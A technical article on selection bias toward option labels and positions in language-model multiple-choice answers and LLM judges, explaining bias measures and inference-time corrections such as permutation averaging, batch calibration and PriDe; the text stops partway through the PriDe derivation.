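# Removing label bias from language model answers at inference time: PriDe, UniBias and CalibraEval compared

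## Preferences for option labels and how they are measured

A large language model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the preceding text. Researchers often test such models with multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark a one-letter reply without interpreting it. Many standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning use this format, and so do LLM judges, which are language models that decide which of two answers is better. The score is meaningful only if the model picks an option for its content, but many models also favour an option because of its label, such as A, or its place in the list. Researchers call this tendency selection bias, meaning a systematic error rather than social prejudice.

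Selection bias can shift a benchmark score by many points, change the ranking of models, and reverse an LLM judge's verdict when the two answers are swapped. Retraining may reduce it but requires access to the model's parameters and a lot of computation. Several groups have therefore developed corrections that work at inference time, while the trained model is answering. Contextual calibration and PriDe estimate how strongly a model favours each label and divide that preference out of its output. UniBias switches off the internal components that carry the preference. CalibraEval, a method for LLM judges, learns a correction that makes verdicts agree when the answers are swapped.

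### How a letter becomes an answer

A typical prompt gives the question, then the options, each behind its label, and ends with the word "Answer:". The model handles text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, an unnormalised score for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. An evaluator who cares only about the $n$ option labels $d_1, \dots, d_n$ can apply it to their logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ alone:

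$$P(d_i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_j}}$$

These values are the first-token probabilities, and the label with the highest one counts as the model's answer. Calculating them involves small decisions. For example, most vocabularies have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it, so Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, add the two logits together before applying softmax.

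Suppose a model assigns logits of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to the labels A to D. Softmax gives 49%, 33%, 11% and 7%, so the model answers A. If 0.6 of A's logit came from a preference for the letter rather than the option's content, removing that preference would give A 34% and B 42%, and the model would answer B. A modest preference can therefore change the answer when the two leading options are close.

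Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A, heat, which is correct. They then rotated the options so that heat was at B, C and D in turn. The model still answered A each time, which was now electrical, then solar, then light. In those three orders, the model gave heat 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability and the rest to the option at A.

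A pairwise judgement is a multiple-choice question with $n = 2$. The judge reads a task and two candidate answers, labelled A and B or 1 and 2, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the two labels. The only possible reordering is to swap the answers. If a model writes out its reasoning or a full answer, the evaluator needs a different way to read its choice, and the model's bias can differ too.

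### Moving the correct answer

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed the size of the effect on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Without changing the difficulty of the questions, they moved every correct answer to the same position, first A, then B and so on, and measured accuracy each time.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Range |
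|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| falcon-40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

llama-30B trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 14 points with the answer options in their original order, but led by almost 3 when every correct answer was at A. On a sample with equally many correct answers under each letter, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

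The preferred letter varies between models with no obvious rule. Falcon-40B scored highest when the correct answers were at C, and its instruction-tuned version when they were at D. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern within model families trained on the same data, though each model's preferences tended to stay roughly the same across subjects. Adding worked examples to the prompt could reverse a preference. For instance, llama-30B was biased against C without examples and towards it with five.

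### Label or place

The option labelled A usually comes first, so a model that favours it may prefer the symbol itself (token bias) or the option's place in the list (position bias). Zheng and colleagues separated these biases in two ablations on gpt-3.5-turbo. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each label then appeared in every position, so any remaining preference for a label had to come from token bias. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, which left only position bias.

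Their measure was RStd, the standard deviation of recall across labels, which is zero when a model finds correct answers equally often under every label. On MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points with the usual prompt, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with no labels. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. They concluded that token bias was the main cause. Using other symbols did not reliably help, as RStd on MMLU was 6.8 with lower-case letters and 3.8 with digits. It was 6.1 when the model was told that the options were in random order, and 4.5 when it was asked to reason step by step.

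Removing the labels appeared to correct gpt-3.5-turbo's bias while lowering its accuracy on MMLU by only half a point, but the open models fared worse. Their accuracy usually fell, and Zheng and colleagues advise against removing labels. Without labels there is no single token to compare, so they computed the likelihood of each option's full text, adjusted for its length, and took the highest. This weakens the ablation for the open models, because the new scoring rule may have contributed to any drop in RStd.

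Removing the option labels did not always eliminate the bias. Little remained in llama-13B and gpt-3.5-turbo, but llama-30B, vicuna-v1.3-33B and falcon-40B kept a pronounced position bias. In the 13B and 70B versions of llama-2, RStd rose slightly on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, possibly because the label and position biases had partly offset each other.

### Measuring preference and agreement

The simplest measure of selection bias is a count of how often a model picks each letter. The trouble is that a benchmark may have more correct answers under A than under D, and a perfect model would then produce uneven counts. RStd avoids this by using recall. For label $i$, the recall $r_i$ is the share of questions with their correct answer under $i$ that the model gets right, and

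$$\mathrm{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the recalls. If one treats llama-30B's four accuracies in the table above as recalls, their standard deviation comes to 9.7 points. The measure assumes that correct answers fall under the labels at random. If the hard questions of a benchmark happened to have their answers at D, recall there would drop without any bias.

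Choi and colleagues use two measures related to RStd. The relative standard deviation (RSD) divides the spread by mean accuracy, so the same spread gives a less accurate model a higher RSD. Their own measure, the choice Kullback-Leibler divergence (CKLD), is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of questions whose correct answer has label $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the model's choices with that label. CKLD is zero when the two distributions match, even if the model chooses each label on the wrong questions.

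None of these measures follows a single question through several orders. Consistency does: it is the share of questions on which a model chooses the same content however the options stand. Ok and colleagues work with its complement, the flip rate, and prove a neat relation between the two kinds of measure. Ask every question once per rotation, so that each option visits each letter once. A question whose answer stays on the same content then puts exactly one answer on every letter, and adds nothing to any imbalance. Only flipping questions can tilt the totals. Let $f$ be the distribution of all answers over the letters, $g$ the distribution for flipping questions alone, and $\mathrm{FL}$ the flip rate. Then $f - 1/n = \mathrm{FL}\,(g - 1/n)$ at every letter, and so

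$$\mathrm{std}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{std}(g)$$

They call $\mathrm{std}(g)$ the positional skew. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets the same overall score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.2. Under these rotations, RStd also factors into the flip rate times the spread of the flipping questions' accuracy over the letters. A single bias score therefore can't show whether a correction made answers more stable or only spread the unstable ones more evenly.

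Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement among several raters that allows for chance. Here each order of the options plays the part of a rater. With $m$ orders, and $n_{ij}$ the number of orders in which question $i$ received content $j$, the agreement on question $i$ is $P_i = \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1) / [m(m-1)]$. If $\bar P$ is the average of these values and $\bar P_e$ the sum of the squared overall shares of each content category, then

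$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The categories have to be the contents of the options, such as "the answer from system X", because a judge that always picks A would agree with itself perfectly if the categories were letters.

The intraclass correlation measures the same kind of agreement for numerical scores, including probabilities. In its simplest form it is $(MS_B - MS_W)/(MS_B + (m-1)MS_W)$, where the mean square $MS_B$ measures how much the scores vary between questions and $MS_W$ how much they vary between orders of the same question. If a swap moves a judge's probability for one answer from 0.9 to 0.6, kappa does not change, because the verdict is the same, but the intraclass correlation falls.

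A judge can have high agreement and still judge poorly. For example, two judges might each see ten pairs of answers in both orders, with one answer in each pair from system X and the other from system Y. One judge always prefers the longer answer, and the other always says A. The longer answer comes from X in five pairs and from Y in five, and the shorter answer is better in six of the ten.

| Judge | Accuracy | Consistency | Fleiss' kappa | Intraclass correlation | RStd |
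|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the longer answer | 40% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
| Always says A | 50% | 0% | −1 | −1 | 50 points |

The first judge scores perfectly on every measure of bias and agreement, but it is right less often than the second judge, which ignores the answers.

### Averaging over orders

The reference correction is permutation averaging: put the same question with the options in several orders, note the probability that each option receives under whatever label it carries, and average by content. In symbols, for a set $\mathcal{I}$ of orders,

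$$\tilde P(o_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{I}} P(\text{label of } o_i \text{ in order } I)$$

Each option appears in turn under the favoured label and in the favoured position, so token bias and position bias should both largely cancel. PriDe builds on this procedure by splitting each observed probability into a part due to label preference and a part due to the option's content.

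Averaging gives the correct answer to the radiator question. Heat totals 0.44 + 0.44 + 0.32 = 1.20 over the three rotated orders, while no other option totals more than 0.68, and heat also led in the original order. A majority vote over the same four replies would have ended in a four-way tie.

Using all possible orders requires $n!$ passes through the model, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and over 3.6 million for ten. The usual compromise is to use only the $n$ cyclic rotations, which still pair each option with each label exactly once. Zheng and colleagues obtained similar results from other sets of $n$ orders with the same property. They did not try all orders on the five-option benchmark CommonsenseQA because it would have taken too many passes. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which returned text but no probabilities, they sampled 100 replies to approximate each distribution, which multiplies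 the API cost again. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that models express, treats permutation as the only workable remedy when a hosted model returns only text.

Rotating the options keeps each one next to the same neighbours, except where the list wraps around from the end to the beginning. Ok and colleagues note that the flip rate over rotations is only a lower bound on the flip rate over all orders.

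Averaging also affects more than the label preference. Zheng and colleagues found that it corrected more answers than it spoiled, but it flattened the distributions and sometimes overturned answers that the model had given with high confidence. Because the average over all rotations is the same whichever rotation one starts from, its consistency across rotations is perfect by construction, so any improvement in the answers has to be measured by accuracy.

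A variant that needs less computation runs the model twice, once with the options in a given order and once with the order reversed, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Ok and colleagues tested it on questions with at least three options. It cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst placement of the correct answer from 16.7 to 8.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. The share of questions on which the models gave the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

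Reversal pairs A with D and B with C, so it cancels a preference that changes steadily from A to D, but not a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones.

### The size of the bias in recent models

Label preferences in small and medium-sized open models have changed little since 2023. The 16.7 points are an average over dozens of open checkpoints with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024, while the six models in the table above ranged from 7.1 to 30.8. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. Ok and colleagues also found that the flip rate falls as accuracy rises (a rank correlation of −0.95) and that flips are concentrated on questions where the two leading options have similar probabilities. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the answer-moving test on exam questions for teachers and found that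 some models avoided D. It did not find the preference for A that its account of the earlier work had suggested.

Stronger models change their answers less often when the options in ordinary benchmarks are reordered, but they may also answer the same prompt differently on a second try, a problem that first-token scoring does not have. Ok and colleagues asked three closed OpenAI models for one-letter answers to 535 MMLU questions, and compared two calls with the options in the same order with two calls in different orders. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and 1.6% when it changed. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answer on 6.2% and 6.7%, respectively. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear effect of order, with 16.8% for the same order and 21.0% for different orders. A conservative test found no preferred letter in any of the three models.

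In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba ran every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models are right so often that answer order can change little, so finding no bias on an easy benchmark is weak evidence that a model has none.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used harder material in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, with 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions that each had between 4 and 32 options. They asked six current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each question eight times with the options in the same order and eight times in varying orders, mostly at low reasoning effort. Reordering the options raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over repeating the question with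 the order unchanged.

The study behind that number moved each label together with its option, so it measured only preference for position. The same experiment gave a gap of about 26 points on Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities directly to the options it receives. The gap was 36 to 69 points for twelve open imitations of Jev, which pick the most probable option without reasoning first, much as first-token scoring does.

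Accuracy scores showed hardly any of this. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1 Sol went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong answer to another on 52, for a net gain of six correct answers.

The order of the options still affects pairwise judgments, even in frontier models. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, showed models two versions of a machine-learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 were right 86 to 88% of the time when each order counted separately, but right in both orders on only 78 to 79% of pairs. The older Opus 4.6 scored about 66% and 43% on these measures, so it was right in exactly one order on about 46% of pairs. These rates overstate the problem for everyday judging because the benchmark leaves out pairs that a panel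 of models had solved in both orders, and because some of the disagreement is random when each order is sampled only once. Even so, models were right more often when they read the sound version first.

The 2023 finding that an option's label matters more than its position looks less secure for newer models. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) hid the questions of a Ukrainian judges' exam and showed models only the four options, to see which they preferred when they had little to go on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%, while GPT-5.6 chose almost evenly. Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and with digits. Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option at nearly the same low rate (9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0%), but its rate for the last option varied between 31% and 48%. Ovcharov concludes that the bias on these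 items depends mainly on position and secondarily on the label token.

His test does not directly contradict the earlier ablations, because he used different models and did not show them the question. The dispute also matters less for a correction that works on output probabilities. As long as A always comes first, a preference for the letter A and a preference for the first position raise the same probability, so one estimate covers both.

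## Estimating the prior from empty inputs and from batches

Researchers first divided out label preferences in text classification, where the labels are words rather than letters, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The arithmetic is the same for multiple-choice questions and pairwise judgements, but its assumptions may not hold there.

### Biases from the examples in a prompt

In-context learning means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before a new case, without changing the model's parameters. A prompt might contain two film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then a third for the model to label. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that this worked erratically in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Reordering four example reviews could change the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%.

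They identified three biases behind this. Majority label bias makes the model favour the label most examples have, and recency bias makes it favour the labels nearest the end of the prompt. Recency bias can outweigh majority label bias. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Common token bias makes the model favour words that are frequent in its training text. On a balanced set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

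The majority effect may be weaker in later models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, varied the label balance of eight examples on 197 two-label tasks. In the Llama-2 and Mistral models they tested, bias rose noticeably only when one label had a single example or none.

Together these biases often amount to a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave far too many reviews a high probability of being positive, but moving the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% would have made it 94% accurate. Finding that threshold directly requires labelled data, which most of the methods below try to avoid using.

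### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues replace the test input with a content-free one such as "N/A", keep the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measure the label probabilities. An unbiased model should give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each. With their two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability of label $y$ for input $x$, with the rest of the prompt fixed, and let $\hat\pi(y)$ be the estimated label prior. Contextual calibration sets $\hat\pi(y) = P(y \mid \text{N/A})$ and chooses

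$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y)}$$

A review that the model scores as 60% positive now counts as negative, because 0.40/0.382 (1.05) is larger than 0.60/0.618 (0.97). With two labels, $p/\hat\pi > (1-p)/(1-\hat\pi)$ holds exactly when $p > \hat\pi$, so the procedure only moves the threshold from 0.5 to the estimated prior.

One can subtract the prior instead of dividing by it. With two labels, both methods pick the same one, but with three they may differ. Suppose the prior is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and an item scores 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. Division picks the third label, whose ratio is 1.3, while subtraction picks the first, which exceeds its prior by 0.05. Zhao and colleagues found division better for classification and subtraction better for generating text.

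In their experiments, they averaged the probabilities from three fillers: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. With no examples in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on AG News, a set of news stories on four topics, from 43.9% to 73.9%. On the same dataset, the method came close to the best divisors they could find using labelled data. There was less to gain where the model already did well, and with eight examples in the prompt, its accuracy on film reviews slipped from 95.6% to 95.3%. These results are old and come from a model much weaker than today's.

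### Does "N/A" measure the right prior?

Contextual calibration assumes that a model has the same label preference on an empty input as on real inputs. If that were true, the choice of filler would hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues tried nine fillers, including a combination of three, on film reviews, where the uncalibrated accuracy was 66.5%. All nine raised accuracy, but "the" raised it only to 69.1%, while "the man." raised it to 79.4%.

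"N/A" has its own associations. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, used it to calibrate GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three sets of reviews. The correction left the model slightly more inclined towards "Positive", and a longer string of "N/A" strengthened this bias. Random English words did not have this effect. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) notes more generally that nobody had verified that such fillers are free of content.

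The problem is worse when an input has several parts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Filling both slots with "N/A" produces two identical texts, which the model tends to treat as a positive case, so the estimate includes a preference that the model does not apply to real pairs. Contextual calibration cut the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller version of Google's 2023 model, from 81.2% to 56.9%.

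Multiple-choice questions and pairwise judgements also have several parts. If "N/A" fills every slot, the options are identical, and a model may not choose among them the way it chooses among different options.

### Domain-context calibration

Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed filler with random words from the task itself. They pool the words of the unlabelled texts, draw as many at random as an average text contains, and record the label probabilities for the resulting jumble. They do this $M = 20$ times and average:

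$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j)$$

A jumble of random words from the task's own texts has little meaning but keeps the task's vocabulary, which can itself favour a label. On a set of tweets split almost evenly between "neutral" and "hate", GPT-J favoured neither label when the input was random English words, but random words from the tweets gave "hate" a prior of 0.95. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias, and an estimate from the input "N/A" misses it.

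They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels. Across 24 datasets, they report average improvements of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, both now old models. The difference from contextual calibration was largest on three sets of tweets with no examples in the prompt, where GPT-J scored 56.0 uncalibrated, 30.9 with contextual calibration and 65.9 when calibrated with random words from the task.

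Much of this advantage probably disappears when the labels are letters. When Fei and colleagues renamed the two classes X and Y, random English words worked about as well as words from the tweets, since neither letter is connected with hateful language. Zhou and colleagues found that calibrating with random words lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 65.6%. They suspect that the model finds accidental relations between the jumbled texts.

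### Prototypical calibration

An alternative is to use real inputs without their labels. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, look at how the model's outputs cluster. They run it on an unlabelled estimation set and turn each result into a vector $v$ of log-probabilities, one per label. They then fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions with as many clusters as there are labels:

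$$P(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k \, \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$, $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread and $\alpha_k$ is its share of the inputs. The fitting algorithm alternates between assigning inputs to clusters and re-estimating the clusters. It doesn't match clusters to labels, so Han and colleagues choose the one-to-one matching that maximises the clusters' total log-probability for their assigned labels. Because the result depends on the starting point, they repeat the fit 100 times and keep the one with the highest such total. A new input receives the label of the cluster under which its vector is most likely.

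This method is more flexible than dividing by a prior, because the boundary between labels can curve. It assumes that inputs of different classes produce distinguishable, roughly Gaussian clusters. On a hard entailment task, the outputs of GPT-2-XL, an older 1.5-billion-parameter model, hardly separated the classes, and the method didn't help. Across nine datasets and five models, its average accuracy was 13 points higher than that of the uncalibrated models and 6 points higher than that of contextual calibration.

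Later results were less stable. With PaLM 2-L, the larger version, Zhou and colleagues saw accuracy on a set of yes/no questions fall from 90.0% to 64.4%, with a standard deviation of 22 points over five choices of examples. The two groups also disagree about how much data the method needs. Han and colleagues got acceptable results from a few inputs on three two-label tasks, whereas Zhou and colleagues needed more than 500 before performance stabilized.

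### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues proposed something much simpler, which is to use the model's average prediction over a batch of $M$ real inputs as the prior:

$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(y \mid x_i)$$

It needs no extra passes through the model, since the inputs are the ones it has to label anyway. If they arrive gradually, one can keep a running average. After $b$ batches of equal size, the next one updates the estimate to

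$$\hat\pi_{b+1} = \frac{b}{b+1}\,\hat\pi_b + \frac{1}{b+1}\,\hat\pi_{\text{new}}$$

where $\hat\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the average over the new batch alone. There is no filler to choose, and inputs with several parts cause no special difficulty. The main comparison covered 13 classification tasks, with one example per class in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-S, all tasks | PaLM 2-L, QNLI | PaLM 2-L, all tasks |
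|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 81.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Contextual | 56.9 | 62.4 | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Prototypical | 69.8 | 67.7 | 61.0 | 76.1 |
| Batch | 82.5 | 74.4 | 87.9 | 81.1 |

Batch calibration had the best average accuracy for both models, although it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on three of the 13 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the prior by a strength $\gamma$ before subtracting it, and chose $\gamma$ using labelled examples. This raised PaLM 2-S's average further, from 74.3% to 75.3%, in a run with a single set of examples.

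### Unbalanced batches

The average prediction over a batch reflects both the model's bias and the actual mix of classes. Batch calibration treats the whole average as bias, which is justified only if the classes are about equally common.

Suppose 90% of a batch is positive, and the model always gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and has no preference for either label. The average prediction for "Positive" is still $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which becomes the new threshold. Dividing by this average flips a new item scored 0.80 positive to negative, since 0.80/0.82 = 0.98 is less than 0.20/0.18 = 1.11. It also flips every other item between 0.50 and 0.82, even though most items in the population are positive. Subtracting the prior gives the same result. Averaging log-probabilities, which is how *RBCorr* (2026) describes the method, would raise the threshold to 0.85.

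Small batches can be unbalanced by chance. If two labels are equally common overall, about a third of batches of ten will still split seven to three or worse. With the same model, a batch with seven positives moves the threshold to 0.66. This is a reason to keep a running average and to be cautious about Zhou and colleagues' finding that around ten unlabelled inputs are enough for good results.

One remedy is to remove only part of the estimated prior. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), on a system that scores a fixed list of options, divides by $\hat\pi(y)^{0.75}$ instead of $\hat\pi(y)$. In the example above, this lowers the threshold from 0.82 to 0.76, so the item at 0.80 stays positive, but one at 0.70 still flips to negative. The exponent came from tests against correct answers, and according to the report, the correction lowers accuracy when the labels are extremely imbalanced.

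Han and colleagues anticipated the same problem for prototypical calibration. They drop the cluster shares $\alpha_k$ when labelling new inputs, so that a class isn't favoured just because it is common in the estimation set. Accuracy on two tasks was still highest with a balanced estimation set, but it stayed above that of contextual calibration even when the set was very unbalanced.

If the true share of each class, $s(y)$, were known, one could include it in the correction. The generative calibration paper derives the rule

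$$P_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,\frac{s(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

on the assumption that the model has learned correctly what inputs of each class look like and is wrong only about how common the classes are. Its method has the model generate inputs from the prompt and estimates $\pi(y)$ from those, so the mix of classes in a test batch doesn't enter the estimate. It still sets $s(y)$ to be equal for all classes and leaves estimating the real shares to future work.

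On multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can easily avoid this problem by shuffling the options until each label is correct about equally often. The risk is greater with an LLM judge. If an evaluator always shows a strong system's answer as A and a weak system's as B, A really is better in most pairs, and batch calibration will remove part of that difference as though it were bias. Randomly assigning the answers to A and B avoids this.

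### The bias that remains

A correction can raise accuracy and still leave a model much more accurate on some labels than others. Reif and Schwartz measured accuracy and label bias on 279 tasks, using ten open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They used two measures of bias. One is RSD, which Choi and colleagues also use. The other averages the model's probabilities within each true class, so that an unbalanced test set does not look like bias, then averages across classes and compares the result with an even split.

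Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all and made bias substantially worse in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models when the prompt had eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that placeholders and jumbled words were rare in these models' training data, so the models' responses to them poorly predict their behaviour on ordinary text.

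Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the examples already in the prompt. It removes one example at a time, asks the model to label that text with the help of the others, and records the probabilities. Leaving the example in would let the model copy its label. The method then averages within each true label $\ell$ before averaging across labels:

$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|D_\ell|}\sum_{i \in D_\ell} P(y \mid x_i)$$

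where $D_\ell$ is the set of examples with label $\ell$. In the unbalanced batch above, the positives would average 0.9 and the negatives 0.1, giving a prior of 0.5 and no correction at all. The price is that every example needs a label, which examples in a prompt have anyway.

With eight or sixteen examples, leave-one-out calibration beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin on performance and on both measures of bias. It performed nearly as well as light fine-tuning with much less compute, but considerable differences between labels remained. Bias also persisted on tasks with interchangeable labels such as A, B, C and D, where instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples were often more biased than on the full set of tasks.

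No single method was best in more recent comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, *RBCorr* found that batch calibration improved accuracy the most on four-option datasets, while its own correction generally did so on datasets with two or three options. Both methods usually improved accuracy more than contextual calibration did. *RBCorr*'s correction also reduced bias the most in nearly all cases.

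Other recent work addresses cases where a single fixed prior works badly. An estimate is valid only for the prompt it came from, so a system that picks new examples for every query would need a new estimate each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a way to track the changing prior with less computation. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calibrates each multi-token label as a whole, because a label's length affects its probability, a problem that single-letter labels avoid.

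With two labels, dividing by a prior moves the threshold but never changes the order of the items. If a model gives negative reviews higher positive scores than positive reviews, no estimate of the prior can correct this. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) therefore argues for more flexible corrections. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) likewise argues that calibration brings limited gains because it only rescales and shifts label probabilities.

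All of these methods need a fixed set of labels, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, and they work best when the model's first-token probabilities decide the answer. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) applied a correction of this kind during generation in diffusion models, which fill in text over several steps rather than from left to right. The correction repaired only 4 of 96 test conditions.

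## PriDe: estimating the prior by permuting the options

PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, estimates a model's bias by asking real questions with the options in different orders. Zheng and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as the answer-moving test. If whichever option is placed under A gains probability, the gain must come from the label or the position. Using real questions avoids the associations that a filler such as "N/A" may carry, and moving the options separates the model's preference from the true mix of classes, which averaging over a batch does not. The method works without the correct answers, and it runs the extra orders on only a small share of the questions.

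### Label preference times content

PriDe starts from a simple model of how a label gets its probability. Take a question $q$ with $n$ options, shown in some order $I$, and write $o_{I(i)}$ for the option that stands under label $d_i$. Then

$$P_I(d_i) = \frac{\pi_q(d_i)\; b_q(o_{I(i)})}{Z_I}$$

Here $\pi_q$ is the label prior, and $b_q$ is the probability the model would give each option if the labels had no effect. $Z_I$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

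This involves three assumptions, one of which is that the two factors multiply. A preference for the label A then scales up whichever option is labelled A by the same factor, whether that option is good or bad. Zheng and colleagues describe this as independence between the model's beliefs about labels and its beliefs about options.

PriDe also assumes that neither factor depends on the order of the options. An option such as "all of the above" can break this assumption, because it reads differently at the top of a list than at the bottom.

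PriDe uses one average prior for all questions. The formula allows a different prior for each question, but estimating each one separately would take $n$ passes per question. Zheng and colleagues justify using the average by their finding that a model's preferences are moderately similar across subjects.

### Why the content cancels

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P_I(d_i) = \log \pi_q(d_i) + \log b_q(o_{I(i)}) - \log Z_I$$

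Now average over the $n$ cyclic rotations. Each option stands under label $d_i$ exactly once, so the belief terms add up to the same total for every label:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log P_I(d_i) = \log \pi_q(d_i) + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log b_q(o_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log Z_I}_{\text{the same for every label}}$$

Softmax ignores any constant added to all its inputs, so applying it to these averages leaves only the prior:

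$$\hat\pi_q(d_i) = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_I \log P_I(d_i)\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of each label's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Using all $n!$ orders also works, because each option then appears under each label equally often.

Suppose a model has a prior of 0.7 for label A and 0.3 for label B, and without this bias would give option X a probability of 0.4 and option Y 0.6. When X is labeled A, the products are $0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$ and $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$, so A gets $0.28/0.46 = 0.609$. When Y is labeled A, they are 0.42 and 0.12, so A gets 0.778. The model answers A both times, although without the bias it would choose Y both times.

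The geometric mean of A's two probabilities is 0.688 and that of B's is 0.295. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.7 and 0.3, the prior we started with. Dividing the probabilities from the first order by this prior gives $0.609/0.7 = 0.870$ for A and $0.391/0.3 = 1.304$ for B, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. These match the model's belief, so the answer is now Y.

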